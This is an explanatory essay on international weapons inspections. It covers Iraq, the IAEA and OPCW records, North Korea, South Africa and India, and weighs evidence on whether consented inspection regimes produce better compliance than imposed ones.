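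These results did not closely match how much Iraq cooperated. Some of the most important disarmament took place in 1991, when Iraq was deceiving the inspectors almost daily. In 2002 and 2003 Iraq opened every site, but little was left to remove except some missiles that slightly exceeded the permitted range. Blix also remarked that UNSCOM had hardly ever come across a concealed weapon. It had mainly destroyed weapons that Iraq had declared or that were at declared sites.

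Inspection failed to convince other governments that Iraq's weapons were gone, mainly because Iraq had destroyed weapons without witnesses in 1991 and got rid of many of the records. When it finally wanted to prove that it had disarmed, it could not. Al-Sa'adi told the Iraq Survey Group that the decision to destroy the weapons this way had done Iraq as much harm as the invasion of Kuwait.

Blix warned against treating "not accounted for" as "existing", but a missing record was consistent with Iraq either having the weapons or not having them. His January 2003 update to the Council gave both sides something to use, as MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) noted. UNMOVIC went to many suspected sites on the advice of foreign intelligence agencies but found something at only three, none of it connected with weapons of mass destruction. Governments that already believed in the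 weapons could attribute this to Iraq's skill at hiding them.

Better proof might not have prevented the war. Stieb's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides historians into a security school, which thinks the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which thinks it wanted to preserve and extend American power. More convincing inspections might have made a difference if the security school is right, but probably not if the hegemony school is. President George W. Bush's remarks do not suggest that he was waiting for the inspectors' findings. Pauly quotes him in April 2002, seven months before UNMOVIC began work in Iraq, saying he had made up his mind "that Saddam needs to go".

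## How well have states cooperated with the IAEA and the OPCW?

Iraq opened its sites mainly when it feared an attack or hoped to sell oil. Most other governments admit inspectors year after year without being threatened. Supporters of consented regimes treat this as their best evidence that a state which chose a regime and helps run it will keep cooperating, because the arrangement is partly its own.

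The American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes made the best-known general case for this view in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). Governments can bargain over a draft treaty or refuse to join, so the final text mostly asks for things that members can accept. After a government joins, its officials follow the rules without reopening the decision every year. Governments also generally accept that they ought to keep their agreements. The Chayeses thought that most breaches came from vague wording, a shortage of money or staff, or the time it takes to change a country's practices, so talking and practical help would fix more of them than punishment would.

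The two treaty agencies also give their members a say that Iraq never had. Governments take turns on the IAEA's Board and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. Members of both agencies vote on the budget, and the OPCW's members approve the technical specifications of inspectors' equipment. A government that finds a procedure insulting or too intrusive can try to change it from within the agency.

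### The yearly record

At the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force with the IAEA, and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols. That year the Agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, checked more than 24,000 seals and kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

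Each year the IAEA also reports what it was able to conclude about each country. The table groups the 190 states where it applied safeguards in 2024. A comprehensive agreement covers all of a country's nuclear material.

| Type of agreement | States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with an Additional Protocol and a finished evaluation | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
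| Comprehensive, with an Additional Protocol but an unfinished evaluation | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive, without an Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive, with an outdated small quantities protocol | 15 | None |
| Covering particular items only (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | Those items remained in peaceful use |
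| Voluntary offers by the five recognised nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material at selected facilities remained in peaceful use, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

Only the result in the first row, which the Agency calls the *broader conclusion*, covers undeclared material. It means that the Agency looked for signs of secret nuclear work across the whole country and found none. The 15 states without a conclusion have little or no nuclear material and still use the original text of a protocol that simplifies their safeguards. In 2005 the Board decided that this text was a weakness in the system, and the Agency no longer draws conclusions for states that use it.

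The results for 2025 were similar. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, read to the Board in June 2026, reports 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 with evaluations in progress. The Agency could not reach a conclusion about declared material at several plants in Iran. A state can also lack the broader conclusion when its government is cooperating, as in Ukraine, where the war prevented the government from giving inspectors access to some of its material.

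The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. In 2025 inspectors visited 200 industrial sites in 39 of them, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these sites, 130 were ordinary chemical plants that make none of the chemicals on the Convention's control lists but could be adapted to make weapons. The OPCW planned 210 industrial inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, though the director-general warned that rising costs, poor security and restrictions in several member states might prevent it from finishing the 2026 programme.

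The OPCW's most impressive result is the destruction of weapons. Members had declared 72,304 metric tonnes of chemical agents, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for students. In 2023 the OPCW verified that the last of these stocks had been destroyed, and UN News' *Syria* (2025) calls the Convention "the most successful disarmament treaty on record". Russia and the United States had owned more than nine-tenths of the total, and no outside power could have forced either country to destroy its share. Both did so under foreign inspection, although they finished years late and the US Congress had ordered the destruction of most American stocks in 1985, before the Convention existed.

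Members are less reliable about paying their dues, and non-payment can weaken an inspectorate even when governments admit its inspectors. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and that it might have to pause its work in Syria.

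### Visits to declared sites

Most of these figures show that governments let inspectors into the places they had declared, and that these places mostly contained what the governments said. A state with a secret laboratory can have the same record, as Iraq did before 1991.

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and its safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. During the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited the research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to check the reactor fuel, and they counted it correctly. But in other buildings on the site, which Iraq had not declared and the inspectors did not enter, scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq also secretly separated a few grams of plutonium. In November 1990, three months after the invasion of Kuwait, inspectors returned and found all the declared fuel in place. By then Iraq had begun a crash programme, which it admitted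 to in 1995, to turn that fuel into a weapon.

Clawson (2001), in *Inspections in Iraq*, writes that the earlier inspections "utterly failed" to uncover the programme, and warns that weak inspection can be worse than none if it creates a false sense of security. Clawson is right about the failure, but the warning is less certain because the safeguards did make it harder for Iraq to use its quickest source of bomb material unnoticed. Still, the governments that relied on Iraq's clean record were certainly misled.

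The IAEA's agreements already allowed a *special inspection*, an extra visit that the Agency can request when routine information is not enough, but before 1991 it had never tried to use this power at an undeclared site. Its members had wanted inspections to be predictable and cheap, and they largely were. Inspections are likely to be limited in this way when the rules depend on the inspected states' agreement, because honest members want less disruption and a dishonest one can use their preference to avoid scrutiny.

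The Board's formal findings of non-compliance are better evidence about detection than the yearly totals. By 2025, it had found six states in non-compliance.

| State | First finding | What brought the breach to light |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Inspections that the Security Council ordered after the Gulf War |
| Romania | 1992 | Disclosure by the government that replaced Nicolae Ceaușescu's |
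| North Korea | 1993 | The IAEA's own samples, with American satellite pictures |
| Libya | 2004 | Libya's admission after secret talks with Britain and the United States |
| Iran | 2005 | Public claims by an exile group in 2002 about two hidden sites |
| Syria | 2011 | Israel's bombing of a suspected reactor in 2007 |

The IAEA's own measurements exposed the breach only in North Korea. Its inspectors later did much of the work of establishing what Iran and Libya had done, and they needed access to do it, but someone else usually had to tell them where to look. The table also leaves out states that never tried to cheat because they expected to be caught, and nobody can count those.

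The Additional Protocol seems to have improved cooperation. South Korea's took effect in February 2004, and that summer its government told the IAEA that scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000. It also admitted to a small plutonium experiment from the early 1980s. The Agency had already been asking about the laser work, so the disclosure was not entirely voluntary, but the wider duty to declare gave the government a reason and an occasion to make it. South Korea is not in the table because the Board criticised the experiments but made no formal finding of non-compliance.

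### North Korea says no

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, only once, in 1990. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant at Yongbyon and sent the dust to laboratories, which could estimate when the plutonium had been purified.

The method uses radioactive decay. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so afterwards it builds up again from nothing. If *t* is the number of years since separation, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is approximately

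2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

One year after plutonium is separated, it contains about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241. There are about 10 after two years and 16 after three. The ages of the samples from Yongbyon pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea had therefore probably made more plutonium than it had declared, although the samples could not show how much more.

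The plant's waste might have held evidence of the missing history. American satellite pictures showed two sites nearby that looked like waste stores, one of which appeared to have been covered over and disguised. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea replied that they were military sites with nothing nuclear in them, and accused the Agency of acting on American intelligence. North Korea had consented to inspection, yet its complaint was much the same as the one Iraq was then making about UNSCOM, whose inspections had been imposed.

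The Board backed Blix. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board found the country in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council. The Council only called on North Korea to reconsider and admit the inspectors. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 it made a deal with the United States to freeze its reactor in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years but never got into the two waste sites.

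In December 2002, after the deal had broken down, North Korea expelled the inspectors. The next month it announced that its withdrawal from the treaty was complete, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. Inspectors returned to Yongbyon under a later agreement, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025*, the Agency aims to stay ready to return "if and when requested".

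The inspections succeeded at detection, contradicting North Korea's declaration within a few months. The failure came afterwards, when North Korea withdrew its consent once the inspections threatened it. It would be unfair to blame consent alone, because North Korea might also have refused a Security Council order, and China's reluctance made a strong order unlikely. But the right to leave gave North Korea a way out that looked lawful, and it used the threat of leaving to bargain.

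### South Africa opens its files

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh while it was outside the NPT. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in 1990, and the country joined the treaty in July 1991. Its first report to the IAEA accounted for its nuclear material but did not mention that some of it had been in bombs. De Klerk revealed this to parliament in March 1993 and invited inspectors to see whatever they needed.

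Like Iraq, South Africa had dismantled its weapons with no outside witnesses, and it had also destroyed the designs. But it had kept the daily operating records of its enrichment plant. The uranium-235 that goes into such a plant has to come out in either the enriched product or the waste, so inspectors could use these records to estimate how much bomb material the plant had made and compare this with what the government handed over. The first calculation left some uranium-235 unexplained. After many months studying the records, the Agency judged that the remaining difference was reasonable. Inspectors also interviewed people who had worked on the programme and watched South Africa fill in two test shafts in the Kalahari desert. They found no sign that anything was left.

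Governments believed South Africa within about a year, but years of inspection did not make them as confident about Iraq. South Africa's better records explain part of the difference, but its reasons for disarming mattered at least as much. The war in Angola was over, apartheid was ending, and de Klerk wanted the country back in international trade and diplomacy. An accurate confession would help him achieve that, provided inspectors did not later discover a lie, which would ruin the effort. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, had found that each new confession made his position worse.

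South Africa's case shows how well consented inspection can work when a government wants to be open. It is weak evidence that consent makes a government want to be open, because de Klerk had decided to give up the bombs before he signed any agreement.

### The inspection nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections were meant to solve the problem of undeclared sites. No member had requested one by July 2025, more than 28 years after the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No member had requested the Convention's formal investigation of alleged use either.

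States have often accused one another of violations. In the Convention's first years the United States repeatedly accused Iran, which denied it, but never asked for an inspection to settle the matter. When a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia. It asked the OPCW to confirm which chemical had been used but did not demand a search of any Russian laboratory. The OPCW has done similar work on request in several countries, including Germany, Malaysia and Ukraine.

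One reason for this restraint is that an accuser has to name a site, which may expose a spy or reveal that a message was intercepted. Another is that the accused state has time to remove evidence. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the border, and may then keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours. Inspectors can watch what leaves in the meantime, but small amounts of chemicals are easy to destroy or carry away. If the team then finds nothing, the accused government can present the result as proof of its innocence. It may also demand an inspection in return, and the Executive Council can make the accuser pay for the original inspection if it abused the procedure.

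Challenge inspections might deter cheating without ever being used, but only if states think that someone may request one, and members' preparations suggest that few of them expect it. By May 2025, 51 states had not designated the border crossings where an inspection team would arrive, and the OPCW had no record of the radio frequencies its inspectors could use in 107 states. The Convention requires states to provide both. Some of these governments are probably just short of staff, as the Chayeses would expect, but so many would be unlikely to omit this information if challenge inspections happened every year.

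In March 2026 the OPCW's director-general told the Executive Council that the organisation had no authority to investigate alleged chemical attacks in Sudan on its own initiative. The IAEA is better placed, because under an Additional Protocol its own staff can decide to ask for access. But it has not pressed for a special inspection against a government's wishes since North Korea refused one in 1993. Both treaties provide strong inspection powers that their members have been reluctant to use, and the good record of cooperation comes from less intrusive inspections.

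Verifying the destruction of a declared stockpile also does not show that a state has no weapons left, because it may have hidden some. The OPCW had verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared, but AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that dozens of undeclared munitions were later found there, in a search assisted by the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's.

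### One ban for all, or two classes of member

The NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention both rest on consent, but only the Convention gives all its members the same duties. The NPT lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons and choose which plants to offer for inspection. Its other members may do neither. In return, the five promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The Convention applies the same ban and the same inspections to every member.

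The Chemical Weapons Convention nearly divided its members into two classes, as the NPT does. During the negotiations, the United States proposed that states with chemical weapons could keep a small part of their stocks, about 2% in the American case, until every country capable of making such weapons had joined. Other governments objected that this would repeat the NPT's division, and President George H. W. Bush dropped the idea in May 1991.

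India is a good test of whether this difference matters, because it rejected the unequal treaty and joined the equal one. It has refused to sign the NPT since 1968 and has always called it discriminatory; in 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be its foreign minister, described the system as "nuclear apartheid". Yet India signed the Chemical Weapons Convention as soon as it opened for signature in January 1993, and ratified it in 1996. In 1997 it declared a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes, although it had said in a 1992 joint declaration with Pakistan that it had no chemical weapons. It finished destroying the stockpile under OPCW inspection in 2009. India would hardly have exposed its own false statement to join the treaty if it objected to inspection itself.

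But nuclear weapons were worth more to India than chemical weapons. China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, had nuclear weapons, and Pakistan eventually acquired them too. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and valued the nuclear option for prestige as well as security. Chemical weapons offered little that India could not get in other ways. Security alone might therefore explain why India joined the Chemical Weapons Convention but stayed out of the NPT.

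Two later decisions help to separate these explanations. In 1996 India refused to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests for every member. Indian diplomats argued that the ban was equal only in form, since the five nuclear-weapon states had already tested their weapons and could go on improving them with computers. The argument had merit, but a rule that was equal in form was not enough to make India give up something it wanted. Between 2005 and 2008, India negotiated an exemption from the rules on nuclear trade. It agreed to put 14 of its power reactors under IAEA safeguards and kept its military plants outside them. No other country outside the NPT has such an arrangement. India accepted an unequal system once the inequality worked in its favour, which suggests that it had objected mainly to its own lower status.

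Equality mattered, though less than India's speeches implied. It probably made joining the Convention easier to defend at home, and the American 2% proposal would have made it harder. But equality could not outweigh a strong military reason for staying out.

Nearly every state has joined the NPT, which treats its members unequally, and nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which treats them equally. Egypt has refused to join the Convention as long as Israel stays out of the NPT. Although the Convention would treat Egypt the same as every other member, Egypt is comparing its position with Israel's across both treaties.

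Some states have resisted further inspection while objecting to the NPT's unequal obligations. Brazil has kept its safeguards agreement in force for decades, but its 2008 defence strategy ruled out any extension of its NPT duties, including the Additional Protocol, until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Egypt has also declined the protocol and complains of the same imbalance. Both may have other motives, such as protecting Brazil's enrichment technology from foreign eyes. Without the protocol, the IAEA cannot draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in either country remains in peaceful activities. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoided this problem by giving every member the same intrusive duties from the start, but no member has yet requested a challenge inspection of another, the most intrusive measure the treaty allows.

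## Does consent itself make compliance more likely?

Most governments let treaty inspectors into the places they have declared, while Iraq repeatedly shut UNSCOM out. Consent might explain the difference, but so might the kinds of state inspected under each system. A government that never wanted chemical weapons gives up little by joining a treaty against them. The Security Council orders inspection only after a serious dispute has begun, often with a government that has already lied or gone to war. Because of this *selection effect*, treaty members could comply far more often than states under Council orders even if consent itself had no effect.

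Suppose, for example, that 80 of 100 states are willing to be open and 20 are reluctant. In any year, a willing state has a 90% chance of cooperating fully with inspectors and a reluctant state a 40% chance, whether the inspections come from a treaty or an order. Seventy willing states and five reluctant ones join a treaty. The Council then orders inspections in ten of the reluctant states that stayed out.

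| Group | Willing states | Reluctant states | Expected to cooperate | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty members | 70 | 5 | 63 + 2 = 65 | 87% |
| States under Council orders | 0 | 10 | 4 | 40% |

The gap is 47 percentage points, and consent accounts for none of it. In general:

observed gap = change that signing caused in the members + gap that would have existed anyway

In this example, signing has no effect. Comparing the five reluctant members with the ten reluctant states under orders would show this, since the rate is 40% in both groups. But reluctant governments have good reason to look willing, which makes them hard to identify. Selection can also hide a real benefit of consent, because a government that plans to cheat may join a treaty for cover or for the technology that comes with membership.

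### Do states comply because treaties require little?

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, held that most states intend to keep their treaties and fail to do so because the wording is vague or they lack the means. But they wrote that nobody can verify the general level of compliance, and asked how anyone would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They treated states' tendency to comply as a working assumption, useful to people who draft and run treaties, and gave reasons to find it plausible.

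One reason consent may make compliance more likely is that officials follow routine, and anyone in a ministry who proposes an open violation must work hard to persuade colleagues. Months of negotiation among departments and with other governments can also change officials' views of their state's interests.

Only the point about negotiation depends much on consent. Officials can get used to an order as well as to a treaty, and Iraqi officials worked with UNSCOM's monitors for several years. But Iraq never went through the long internal bargaining that might have given its ministries a stake in the rules. Chayes and Chayes also note that victors seem to want the loser's signature on a peace treaty, and they mention the Council's insistence that Iraq accept Resolution 687. This shows that governments value signatures, but it is weaker evidence that consent makes compliance more likely than a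 change in the signer's behavior would be.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, agreed that compliance is generally high but thought it proved little. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music lessons have done harm. She counts wrong notes at concerts and finds few, even in the district that cut rehearsals by 75%, but that district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose what to attempt, and rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

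Downs and colleagues account for difficulty by using a treaty's *depth of cooperation*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In their example, two countries that each charge a 100% tariff would both gain from cutting their tariffs together. But each would gain more by cheating while the other kept its word, and this temptation grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the cuts deepen. To deter cheating, each country threatens to return to high tariffs. Threatening to do so for two periods is enough to support a 5% cut, but even a permanent threat cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

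Several arms agreements fit this account. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers at about the existing level. The second, in 1979, allowed the two sides' nuclear weapons to increase by 50% to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, required much more, and its members broke it. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% over its announced size, and two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. Some of the treaty's terms were vague, but its tonnage limits were clear, so the Chayeses' usual explanations do not fit these violations well.

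The treaties from the end of the Cold War fit the theory of Downs and colleagues less well. They abolished a whole class of missiles and cut strategic launchers by about 30%, with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so we cannot know what it would have built without the treaties. That is reasonable, but it makes their theory harder to test, since almost any deep treaty that worked will have had some help from favourable politics.

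The argument weakens the case for consent but does not show that consent has no effect. Most NPT members had no plans for a bomb, so an annual IAEA visit required little of them, whereas the Security Council required Iraq to give up weapons it had recently used in war. Iraq and an average treaty member therefore differed in what was demanded of them as well as in the kind of authority behind the demand. The destruction of the American and Russian chemical stockpiles is a fairer comparison because it was costly, although the United States had decided to destroy most of its stockpile before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed.

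### Guzman's case against relying on consent

International lawyers often defend the requirement of consent by arguing that states will ignore rules they never accepted. Guzman (2011), in *The Consent Problem in International Law*, partly agrees. Consent may raise the overall rate of compliance, but partly because states reject the rules they would find hardest to keep, which changes what the law requires. In the extreme case, everyone would comply if international law's only rule were that people must breathe oxygen. Guzman adds that a rule can be worth having even if many break it. Armies commit war crimes in nearly every war, but the ban is still useful if it prevents some of them.

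This answer is sound for someone who wants high compliance for its own sake but weaker for an inspectorate, because partial compliance may be less useful in inspection. One army's restraint protects people even when another army shows none, but a state that opens nine sites and closes the tenth may leave its neighbours nearly as suspicious as before.

Guzman also argues that states obey rules they did not want. Governments comply with the large majority of World Trade Organization (WTO) rulings against them, even though they fought those cases. But many developing countries accepted the WTO's agreement on patents and copyright only because membership required it, and compliance has been a persistent problem. North Korea freely joined the NPT and later left it.

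The WTO example is weaker than it looks because every member accepted the tribunal's authority when it joined. A member that loses a case has already given general consent and lacks only specific consent to the ruling. Iraq's legal position under the UN Charter was similar. So general consent can be enough for regular compliance, but the WTO differs from the Iraq case in other ways. Its rules apply to the strongest members as well as the weakest, a member that loses today may want the same rules enforced for its own benefit next year, and the winner may retaliate if the loser does not comply.

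Guzman accepts that consent helps compliance in one way. States often exchange promises, and each keeps its own because it wants the other to do the same. This reciprocity is more common under rules that states have agreed to, so consent has a practical value that does not depend on any feeling of obligation. Iraq had no such exchange with the countries that inspected it.

### Signing up to free payments

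Researchers have tried to measure the effect of a treaty commitment separately from selection. Their longest dispute is over Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s founding agreement, under which a government promises to let people exchange currency freely to pay for imports and other current dealings with foreigners. The political scientist Beth Simmons chose this promise for *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) because the IMF does not directly reward governments for making it or punish them for declining.

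Simmons's data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had signed restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, while countries that had not signed did so in 76%. Much of that gap came from differences in the countries' economies and neighbours. After allowing for the differences she could measure, Simmons estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

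von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data to argue that much of the remaining effect was selection too. Countries changed their behaviour before they signed. About four years before signature, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF's own practice explains part of this, because its staff first pressed governments to remove restrictions and only then encouraged them to sign.

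The harder problem is that some causes, such as a government's real commitment to open markets, do not appear in any data. von Stein therefore estimated three equations together. One predicts whether a country signs, another whether a signatory restricts payments, and another whether a non-signatory does. Let *μ* stand for everything unmeasured that makes a country more likely to sign, and *ε* for everything unmeasured that makes it more likely to restrict. If

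Cov(*ε*, *μ*) < 0,

then the hidden causes that lead a government to sign also make it less likely to restrict, and an ordinary regression wrongly credits their effect to the signature. Among signatories the estimated correlation was −0.53, which was very unlikely to be chance. Among non-signatories it was −0.34, which could have been.

With this correction, signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in a country's first year without them. After that, the effect almost disappeared. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because governments have to do so much before signing that those with no intention of complying rarely sign.

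Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen its members and restrain them. A government that means to comply may later face a crisis, and it will then try harder to avoid restrictions because it has staked its reputation on the treaty. They also said that the early change in behaviour could be an effect of the treaty, if governments removed restrictions because they were preparing to sign. Von Stein had anticipated this point, arguing that if reputation were the motive, countries should not slip back after the year of signature, but many did slip back. Countries that eventually signed had also behaved better than the others long before signing was in prospect.

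Their statistical objection was more damaging. One of von Stein's variables marked the years after signature, so it predicted almost perfectly whether a country had signed, which makes estimates from this type of model unreliable. When Simmons and Hopkins reran her model with the hidden correlations set to zero, the estimated effect in the first year rose only from about 10 points to 14. Most of the fall from Simmons's 27 points therefore came from other changes, especially a different way of allowing for the time since a country last restricted payments.

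They then tried *matching*, which pairs each country that signed with a similar one that did not. They took 66 countries over six-year windows and found good partners for between 42 and 47 of them. Partners had the same average record of restrictions over the previous four years and were similar in income, trade and openness to foreign capital. Signing made restrictions about 18 percentage points less likely in the year of signature and 24 points in the next. With so few pairs, the estimates are very uncertain, and the true effect in the year after signature could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 43 points. Matching also cannot remove differences that the measured variables don't reflect.

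A newer analysis partly supports both sides. In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) modelled hidden causes, as earlier work had, but did not assume that those causes follow a particular bell-shaped distribution. They found that signing made restrictions 5.9 points less likely among countries that signed, and would have made them 10.5 points less likely among those that did not. They take the difference as evidence of screening, because the countries that stayed out would have had to change more. The effect among signatories lasted about ten years, much longer than the earlier studies had found.

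Braumoeller and colleagues' estimate of the hidden correlation averaged close to zero, but the plausible values ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive. Still, their results make a modest lasting effect of signing seem more likely than no effect or one of 27 points. If the effect is modest, the 50-point gap in the raw figures exaggerated it several times over, and a simple comparison of inspection regimes could well contain a similar exaggeration.

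### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT is closer to the subject but harder to study, because few states have tried to build nuclear weapons and those that did kept it secret. Supporters of the treaty point out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under it and its safeguards, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. But most members might not have built them even without the treaty. Thirteen statistical studies had looked for a link between the treaty and the spread of nuclear weapons by 2016. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no clear link.

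Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) estimates how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year, then compares members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. Its main result, as reported in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, is that the chance of a country pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

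This is a large effect, and a hidden cause would have to be quite strong to reverse it. But such a cause is easy to imagine, because a government that wants the bomb has good reason to hide its ambition. CSIS describes three types of member. Some never wanted nuclear weapons. Others wanted them but joined under pressure and then found the inspections too hard to evade. In still others, leaders with nuclear ambitions came to power after an earlier government had joined. The treaty restrains only the last two types, and the data don't show which members these are. CSIS concludes that the question may have no statistical answer, though it regards Fuhrmann and Lupu's attempt as the most credible. Small changes in the dates researchers assign to secret programmes can also change results that rest on so few cases.

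Even if the whole effect is real, we cannot credit it to consent, because a state that joins the NPT also receives inspectors, gains access to civilian nuclear technology and faces a greater risk of punishment if it cheats. The inspectors alone might account for much of the difference, and they might have had the same effect if the Council had sent them.

The IMF studies have a related limitation. Countries that did not sign Article VIII were free to restrict payments, and non-members of the NPT had not promised to do without nuclear weapons. The researchers compared states that had made a commitment with states that had not. To learn whether a rule works better when it is chosen, we need to compare states that chose it with states that had the same rule imposed on them.

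### Choosing a rule in the laboratory

Economists can test this with volunteers and small sums of money. In *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions Are Non-deterrent*, Tyran and Feld (2006) put people in groups of three and gave each of them 20 points to keep or pay into a common fund. Each point in the fund earned every member half a point. The group did best if everyone paid in everything, but each person gained 10 points by keeping the full 20. A rule told people to contribute everything, with a fine for those who did not. Breaking the rule was still profitable under the mild fine of 4 points, but not under the severe fine of 14.

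When the experimenters imposed the mild fine, people contributed a little under two-fifths of their points, not much more than with no rule at all. Groups that had voted for the same fine contributed nearly two-thirds. With the severe fine, people contributed almost all their points even when the experimenters imposed it. Choice therefore seems to help most when punishment is too weak to compel obedience, as it usually is for a treaty agency. But the groups that voted for the mild fine may have contained more cooperative people in the first place, and this design did not control for that.

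Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, found a way to remove it. Their volunteers played in pairs drawn from groups of four. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if neither did, each earned 40. A player who cheated a cooperative partner earned 60 and left the partner with 10. Each group then voted on a rule that would cut the cheater's reward from 60 to 48, so that cheating would earn less than cooperating.

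After the vote a computer decided at random whether to count it. If the computer ignored the vote, it also decided at random whether the rule would apply. Some groups therefore played under a rule they had chosen, and others played under the identical rule because a machine had picked it. The players knew which had happened. Since the researchers also knew how each person had voted, they could compare supporters of the rule who got it by vote with supporters who got it by chance, and do the same for opponents. After this correction, the rule still increased cooperation by about 40% more when the group had chosen it. (That means 40% more than the effect of the imposed rule, and not 40 percentage points.)

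This is the best evidence that choosing a rule can change behaviour apart from selection. But players whose group chose the rule also learned that most of the group wanted it. That information matters in this game because, even under the rule, a player does better by cooperating only if the other player is likely to cooperate too. The players might have responded mainly to what they learned about one another, and little to having had a vote.

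Later experiments suggest that the news mattered a great deal. Gallier (2020), in *Democracy and Compliance in Public Goods Games*, used a weak fine like Tyran and Feld's and separated the effects of selection, the information in the vote's result, and taking part in the decision. Groups that voted for the rule contributed more, but taking part had no direct effect once Gallier allowed for selection and information. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the 2010 result with a new statistical method. They also ran an experiment in which people worked alone on a task and nobody's pay depended on anyone else's effort, and found that choosing the policy made no difference.

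Who takes part may also matter. Vollan and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation and Authoritarian Values*, made a similar comparison with students and workers in China and found that an imposed rule worked at least as well as one chosen by vote, which they linked to participants' respect for authority. *Centralized Sanctioning and Legitimate Authority Promote Cooperation in Humans* (Baldassarri and Grossman, 2011) studied more than 1,500 Ugandan farmers and varied how the person who could fine others was chosen. Farmers contributed more when their group had elected this monitor than when a lottery had picked one. This is the nearest laboratory parallel to letting states choose their inspectors, although an elected monitor may also have seemed more competent.

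### From volunteers to governments

Players in the laboratory experiments who voted against the rule were still bound by it if they lost, whereas a government that dislikes a treaty can stay out. The experiments therefore test whether having a say makes people more cooperative, including people who did not get what they wanted. Having a say in this sense is closer to general consent than to the specific consent in a safeguards agreement.

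The imposed rules in these experiments were also unusually fair. They were imposed by a computer with no interest in the outcome, and they applied to every player alike. Iraq received its orders from a Council in which its recent enemies had vetoes, and those enemies did not have to accept the same inspections. The experiments may therefore understate how much people resent an imposed rule, or at least one that comes from a rival. But that resentment would be partly about unequal treatment, which can also occur under a treaty.

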